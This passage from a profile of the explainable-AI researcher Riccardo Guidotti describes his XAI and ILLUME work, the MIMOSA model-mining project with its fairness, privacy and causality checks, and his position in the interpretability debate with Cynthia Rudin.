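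The other links are an interpretation, since Guidotti doesn't draw them in these papers. TX-Means builds a separate set of groups for each customer, and LORE builds a separate tree for each decision, so both avoid using one model for everybody. MyWay tested what drivers gain from pooling their routines, and the 2018 plan likewise combines individual results into a collective one. Like TX-Means, the plan uses the Jaccard distance and the Bayesian information criterion, in this case to compare rules by the people they cover and to decide how many rules to keep.

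The closest parallel to Guidotti's thesis comes near the end of the same paper, where Pedreschi and colleagues suggest "watchdog platforms". People would use these to share records of automated decisions made about them, with their privacy protected, so that researchers could work out how a company's black box behaves. The platforms resemble the network of personal data stores in the thesis, but their purpose is to check companies instead of improving services.

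### The XAI project and ILLUME

The local-to-global plan became the core of XAI, a project for which Giannotti won an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (ERC). It started in September 2019 and ended in September 2024 according to KDDLab's *Science and technology for the eXplanation of AI decision making*, or in 2025 according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Besides new methods, the project covered causal explanations, the legal side of the GDPR, and applications in health and fraud detection. CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making* lists the 2019 LORE article, the ground-truth study and *GLocalX* among the project's publications. The project eventually tested explanations on people too. The list includes a study by Panigutti, Beretta, Giannotti and Pedreschi of how explanations affect whether users take the advice of clinical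 AI systems.

The most recent major result is ILLUME, by Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, in *Explanations Go Linear* (2025). In this paper, Guidotti accepts much of the case against LORE, his best-known method. He and his colleagues criticise local surrogates, including LORE, as unstable, slow, sensitive to their settings and sometimes misleading, and attribute these problems mainly to the artificial neighbours.

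ILLUME does not create new neighbours for each case. It trains one surrogate for the whole black box, but first translates each case into a few new features. A neural network chooses the weights for this translation separately for each person:

z = W(x) · x

Here x is the person's data, W(x) is that person's table of weights and z is the translated data. A simple model, such as a decision tree or a weighted sum, learns to predict the black box's decision from z. Because the translation only multiplies and adds, ILLUME can convert the result back into the original features. If income has a weight of 0.4 in one new feature, and that feature has a weight of 2 in the simple model, then each unit of income adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to the result. Training also penalises the network if a tiny change in a person's data would change the weights a lot, which should make the explanations more stable.

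Piaggesi and colleagues tested ILLUME on 18 real datasets and on artificial classifiers whose correct explanations were already known, the kind of test Guidotti had proposed in his ground-truth study. They report that its explanations were more accurate, robust and faithful than those of existing methods, and faster to produce.

ILLUME has two limitations. A neural network produces the weights, so a person can read her explanation but can't see why the network gave her those weights. And when the surrogate's prediction for a case differs from the black box's, ILLUME uses the explanation for the most similar case that has the same black-box decision and on which the two models agree. The researchers call the result "perfect fidelity", but the person gets an explanation produced for someone else.

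The ERC has since funded a follow-on project through its Proof of Concept scheme. Each winner in the 2025 round received €150,000, according to Horizon Europe Ukraine's *ERC has published the outcomes of the last 2025 round*. The team plans to use ILLUME in pharmacology and cancer research, where a new hypothesis may be more useful than a prediction. It also wants to simplify the software's interface and extend it to genetic data, time series and images, according to CORDIS. The project, now called Illume4Science, was launched in Pisa on 21 May 2026, where Piaggesi and two colleagues from the Scuola Normale presented it and Guidotti led a panel of scientists on AI in their fields, according to the programme, Scuola Normale Superiore's *(X)AI4Science ERC PoC XAI Project Kick-off* (2026).

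## What does he teach, lead and argue for now?

Guidotti is still an associate professor at Pisa, and his official profiles show no change of post in 2026. In late November 2026, the home page of the MIMOSA project (*Mining Interpretable Models explOiting Sophisticated Algorithms*) still listed him as principal investigator.

### Teaching and organising

According to his University of Pisa profile, he teaches one of the parallel classes on databases for computer science undergraduates and a module on advanced data mining for master's students in data science and business informatics.

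The syllabus of the master's module includes Guidotti's own algorithm, TX-Means. His 2025/26 slides, *Transactional Clustering*, present it after three older algorithms, including CLOPE, which beat it on some of the simpler tests in 2017. The slides start with an example of why ordinary distances fail for shopping baskets. With product names substituted for the items, the four baskets are: bread, milk, eggs and wine; bread, milk and wine; eggs alone; and wine alone. A standard method represents each basket as a row of ones and zeros and merges the first two, which are closest. The squared distance from the wine basket to the average of that pair is 2.25, but to the egg basket it is only 2. The method therefore groups wine with eggs, although those two baskets have nothing in common and both larger baskets contain wine.

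His profiles don't name any doctoral students. He often publishes with other researchers at Pisa, such as Martina Cinquini, Francesco Spinnato and Alessio Cascione, but co-authorship doesn't show that he supervised them.

His part in organising conferences is better documented. With Pedreschi and Monreale, he chaired Discovery Science 2024, a conference on the use of AI and data science in research, held in Pisa that October. Pedreschi, Monreale and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Science*, report 121 submissions and 53 presented papers. He organised the XKDD workshop with Monreale in 2020 but now has a smaller role there. XKDD's *Call for Papers* (2025) lists him on the steering committee, while Spinnato and three others chaired the programme. The 2026 workshop, on 7 September, was about how to tell whether an explanation is good. According to XKDD's *Call for Papers* (2026), MIMOSA paid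 part of the costs and Guidotti co-wrote two of the 26 accepted papers, one on making linear models easier to interpret and one on detecting anomalies in cybersecurity data.

### MIMOSA: from data mining to model mining

MIMOSA stands for "Mining Interpretable Models explOiting Sophisticated Algorithms". Guidotti won a starting grant for the project from the Italian Science Fund on 2 August 2023, and the project runs from 25 March 2024 to 24 March 2029.

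The idea starts from the usual way to get a readable model, which is to grow a decision tree greedily. The algorithm picks the question that best separates the borrowers who repaid from those who didn't, then picks the best next question for each branch, and never revises an earlier choice. This is fast, but it can miss two questions that work well together if neither looks useful alone. This simple procedure produces a simple model, so people who want more accuracy turn to more complex procedures, whose models are also more complex.

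In his summary for the University of Pisa, Guidotti proposes to break this "algorithmic symmetry". The search for a model can be as complicated as necessary, using neural networks, evolutionary algorithms or quantum computing, as long as the resulting model is simple. He calls this "model mining", because the knowledge comes from sophisticated models instead of directly from the data. He also calls the project high-risk, which is fair, since a good simple model may not exist for every problem.

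MIMOSA's *Research* sets out a plan to define suitable models, design ways to find them, add ethical properties and then test the results on real cases. Guidotti has named credit scoring and medical diagnosis as examples. The five members of the project's scientific board are experts, but they are fairly close to him professionally. Carlos Castillo and Francesca Toni gave keynotes at Discovery Science 2024, Georgiana Ifrim spoke at XKDD in 2026, and Luca Longo and Przemysław Biecek have written papers with him.

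### The 2025 formalization

Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, set out the theory. They describe the MIMOSA learning algorithm as a mapping:

X × Y × F → E

X stands for the cases, Y for the outcomes, F for the space of predictive functions, which may be opaque, and E for the space of functions that people can interpret. In the loan example, the bank would supply its old applications, the record of who repaid and a neural network, and get back a small decision tree.

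MIMOSA's tree resembles the surrogate trees in Guidotti's earlier work, but it replaces the network instead of imitating it. Its success therefore depends on whether its predictions about borrowers are correct (accuracy), rather than whether they match the network's (fidelity).

The formalization covers three families of models.

| Family | How it decides | What makes one decision harder to read | What makes the whole model harder to read |
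|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Adds up the weighted features | More features that count | More and larger weights, or curves and interactions |
| Rules and trees | Checks if-then conditions | More conditions in the rule | More rules |
| Instances | Compares the case with known ones | More cases to compare | More stored cases |

Guidotti and his colleagues illustrate the families with invented data on Covid-19. Their instance-based model looks up the five patients most similar to a new one. Four of them don't have Covid, so the model predicts that the new patient doesn't either. A rule-based model predicts Covid for anyone whose lung capacity is above a certain value, which is odd because the infected patients in a small sample shown earlier in the paper have the lower capacities. This happens to illustrate the case for readable models well, because a doctor would question the rule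 at once but might never notice the same pattern inside a neural network.

Two parts of the theory are weaker. Counting rules and weights doesn't show whether people understand a model, a gap that Guidotti's own 2018 survey had pointed out in other people's work. The cognitive evaluations planned in MIMOSA could fill it. The theory also assumes that researchers can always describe the data in features that people understand. This is easy for a loan application, where income and age already have a meaning, but a single pixel has none, and finding meaningful features in an image may take most of the effort.

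### Tests for causality, fairness and privacy

The same paper defines a check for each of three ethical properties.

To check **causality**, the researchers need a graph of what causes what. The model passes if its behaviour fits that graph when someone changes a feature, and fails otherwise. Getting the graph is hard. In *A Bias Injection Technique to Assess the Resilience of Causal Discovery Methods* (2025), Cinquini, Guidotti and colleagues added known amounts of bias to artificial data and ran algorithms that try to recover the causes. Even moderate bias could make the algorithms miss causal links, especially those between a sensitive attribute and the decision. Those links matter most for discrimination, so a model could pass the causality check against a graph that gets them wrong.

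For **fairness**, the model passes if a measure of disparity between groups stays below a chosen threshold. The simplest measure is the difference in acceptance rates. If a bank grants loans to 60% of men and 45% of women, the disparity is 0.15, so the model fails if the threshold is 0.1. The same model might pass under another measure, which compares only the men and women who would have repaid. Guidotti and colleagues accept that no single definition of fairness is enough, so someone still has to choose which measure to use.

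The researchers test **privacy** by attacking the model. In a *membership inference attack*, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, for example by using the fact that models tend to be more confident about cases they have already seen. The model passes if the measured risk is no higher than a threshold, commonly 0.5. Readable models can also compromise privacy, because a very specific rule can reveal something about the few people it was based on.

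The properties can also conflict. For example, anonymising data may hide the patterns that would reveal discrimination. *SafeGen* (2025), by Cinquini, Marchiori Manerba and colleagues, including Guidotti, addresses privacy and fairness together. It uses a genetic algorithm to create artificial records that protect sensitive attributes while keeping the statistical patterns needed for prediction. The researchers report that it strongly anonymised several datasets and preserved or improved fairness.

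MIMOSA's more general answer relies on the *Rashomon effect*, which is that very different models often predict about equally well. If a bank finds three decision trees that are all 85% accurate, it can choose the one that treats men and women most equally without losing accuracy. Guidotti and colleagues want to search such sets of models systematically. But the paper contains no large-scale tests, and they leave open how much computing the search would take, particularly with several ethical constraints at once.

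### Two models that show the idea

The clearest example of model mining, *Generative Model for Decision Trees* (2024), is older than this theory. In it, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues looked for a middle way between greedy algorithms and "optimal" ones, which try to build the best whole tree at once.

Their method starts with decision trees that other algorithms have already trained. A neural network learns to compress each tree into a list of numbers, which is a point in a *latent space*. A genetic algorithm, the kind of search LORE uses to create artificial neighbours, then searches this space for a compact tree that predicts well. The bank would use only the resulting tree to judge an applicant.

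The researchers compared their method with greedy trees, optimal trees and ensembles, which combine many models. They report that it can produce accurate, shallow trees. This supports the basic idea of MIMOSA, but it is a weaker claim than saying one small tree can match the best black box. The paper appeared in the month the project began, so it is better seen as a reason for MIMOSA than as a result of it.

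*PivotTree*, by Cascione, Setzu and Guidotti, is an instance-based model that resembles a decision tree. Its decisions depend on how similar a new case is to certain typical cases, called *pivots*, which it selects from the data. The researchers argue that people often decide this way, by comparing a case with a few memorable ones. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Oral Lesion Diagnosis Through Prototypical Instances Identification* (2025), Cascione, Guidotti and colleagues used PivotTree to detect mouth lesions. They report good performance and also compared the pivots with typical cases that experts had chosen. This comparison is useful because a doctor can judge whether the examples make sense.

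PivotTree can handle images and text because a pretrained neural network can first convert them into numbers. With such inputs, a doctor can see which earlier case the model rated as similar, but not necessarily why. Such a model is only partly interpretable by the standard of the 2025 formalization, which requires the features themselves to be understandable.

### Should anyone explain black boxes at all?

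MIMOSA brings Guidotti closer to the position of Cynthia Rudin, an American computer scientist who won the $1 million Squirrel AI Award in 2022, according to ECML-PKDD's *Speakers*. In a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin recommends using interpretable models instead.

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box. If it were, it would be equivalent to the black box, and people could use the explanation instead. Some explanations must therefore be wrong, and a person who receives one can't tell whether it is. LORE's surrogate, for instance, disagreed with one of the loan models on about one case in thirteen. Rudin adds that for data with meaningful features, such as credit histories and criminal records, a readable model is often about as accurate, so people who use a black box there often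 take on this risk for little or no gain in accuracy.

The usual reply is that readable models can harm people too, by being less accurate. A clear explanation doesn't help a patient whose tumour the model missed. Guidotti and colleagues accept that traditional readable models typically lose accuracy, particularly when the data have many features or complicated relationships, but they also cite evidence that this loss is avoidable for data in tables. Rudin's case is therefore strongest for tabular data, such as loan applications, and harder to make for images or sound.

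Guidotti takes a position between the two. He and his colleagues write that MIMOSA should ultimately replace opaque models, which is Rudin's goal, but they treat the loss of accuracy as a real problem that better search can reduce. He also continues to publish post-hoc methods. Besides ILLUME, the KDD Lab publication record lists a method for explaining groups of cases (2025) and MASCOTS (2026), which finds counterfactuals for time series.

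It makes sense to do both because black boxes are already in use, and a rejected applicant can't make the bank replace its model. But Guidotti goes further. *Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification* (2025), by Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, presents RaMiCo, a method he co-developed that summarises a black box in rules about which single change would alter its decisions. The researchers recommend it particularly for applications where reliability and safety are essential. Here he disagrees with Rudin, who says people should not use an explained black box at all in such cases.

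### Trust, regulation and human values

Guidotti's main public argument for readable models is that people will trust them more. He made it in his MIMOSA proposal and again in a 2025 talk on medicine and traffic safety, where he said that a lack of interpretability holds back the use of AI when safety is critical. This is plausible, but MIMOSA lists estimating trust as something still to be done. More trust isn't always good, either. In a keynote at Discovery Science, Castillo described people who ignore a computer's advice and others who follow it without using their own judgement. If the model is wrong, a clear explanation could lead more people to follow it uncritically.

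He and his co-authors present readable models as a way to comply with the law, and cite the GDPR as an example of a law that mandates explainability. His 2018 survey treated that point as disputed.

The boldest claim is MIMOSA's promise of a new way of designing decision systems that "would be easily aligned with human values". A readable model makes it easier to see when a system goes against someone's values, but it doesn't settle whose values should count. "Easily" is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper, in which Guidotti and colleagues say that interpretability, fairness and privacy can't always all be maximised together.

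He also co-wrote *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2024), a manifesto by Longo, Brcic and colleagues that sets out 28 open problems in nine categories, suggests research directions for each, and calls for more cooperation between disciplines. It won the journal *Information Fusion*'s 2025 Best Paper Award and has more than 500 citations, according to the University of Milano-Bicocca's *Information Fusion 2025 Best Paper Award*. Because it has 19 authors, it is better evidence of what the field considers unsolved than of Guidotti's own views.

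He co-wrote *Social Bias Probing* (2024), on testing language models for social bias, and a 2026 paper that uses them to simulate the effects of online moderation. He doesn't seem to have taken a public position on language models in general or on wider risks from AI, such as a loss of human control.

### Mobility and online behaviour

Guidotti still works on his earlier subjects. His 2025 papers include work on predicting car crashes and on representing people's movements as trees. In *Shape-based methods in mobility data analysis* (2025), Landi and Guidotti studied *shapelets*, short stretches of a journey that help a model tell one kind of trip from another. Shapelets had done well in tests, but nobody knew whether they captured how something moves or just where it was. Landi and Guidotti found that shapelets work for tasks that depend only on the shape of a route, only on the way something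 moves, or on both. They call shapelets only a promising starting point for applying a model trained in one place to another.

In 2026 he turned to behaviour on social networks, with papers on modelling toxic users and on detecting different personalities among users. As in his thesis, he analyses the data that individuals leave behind. The analysis in the thesis was meant to benefit those individuals, but a model of toxic users is presumably more useful to the platform.
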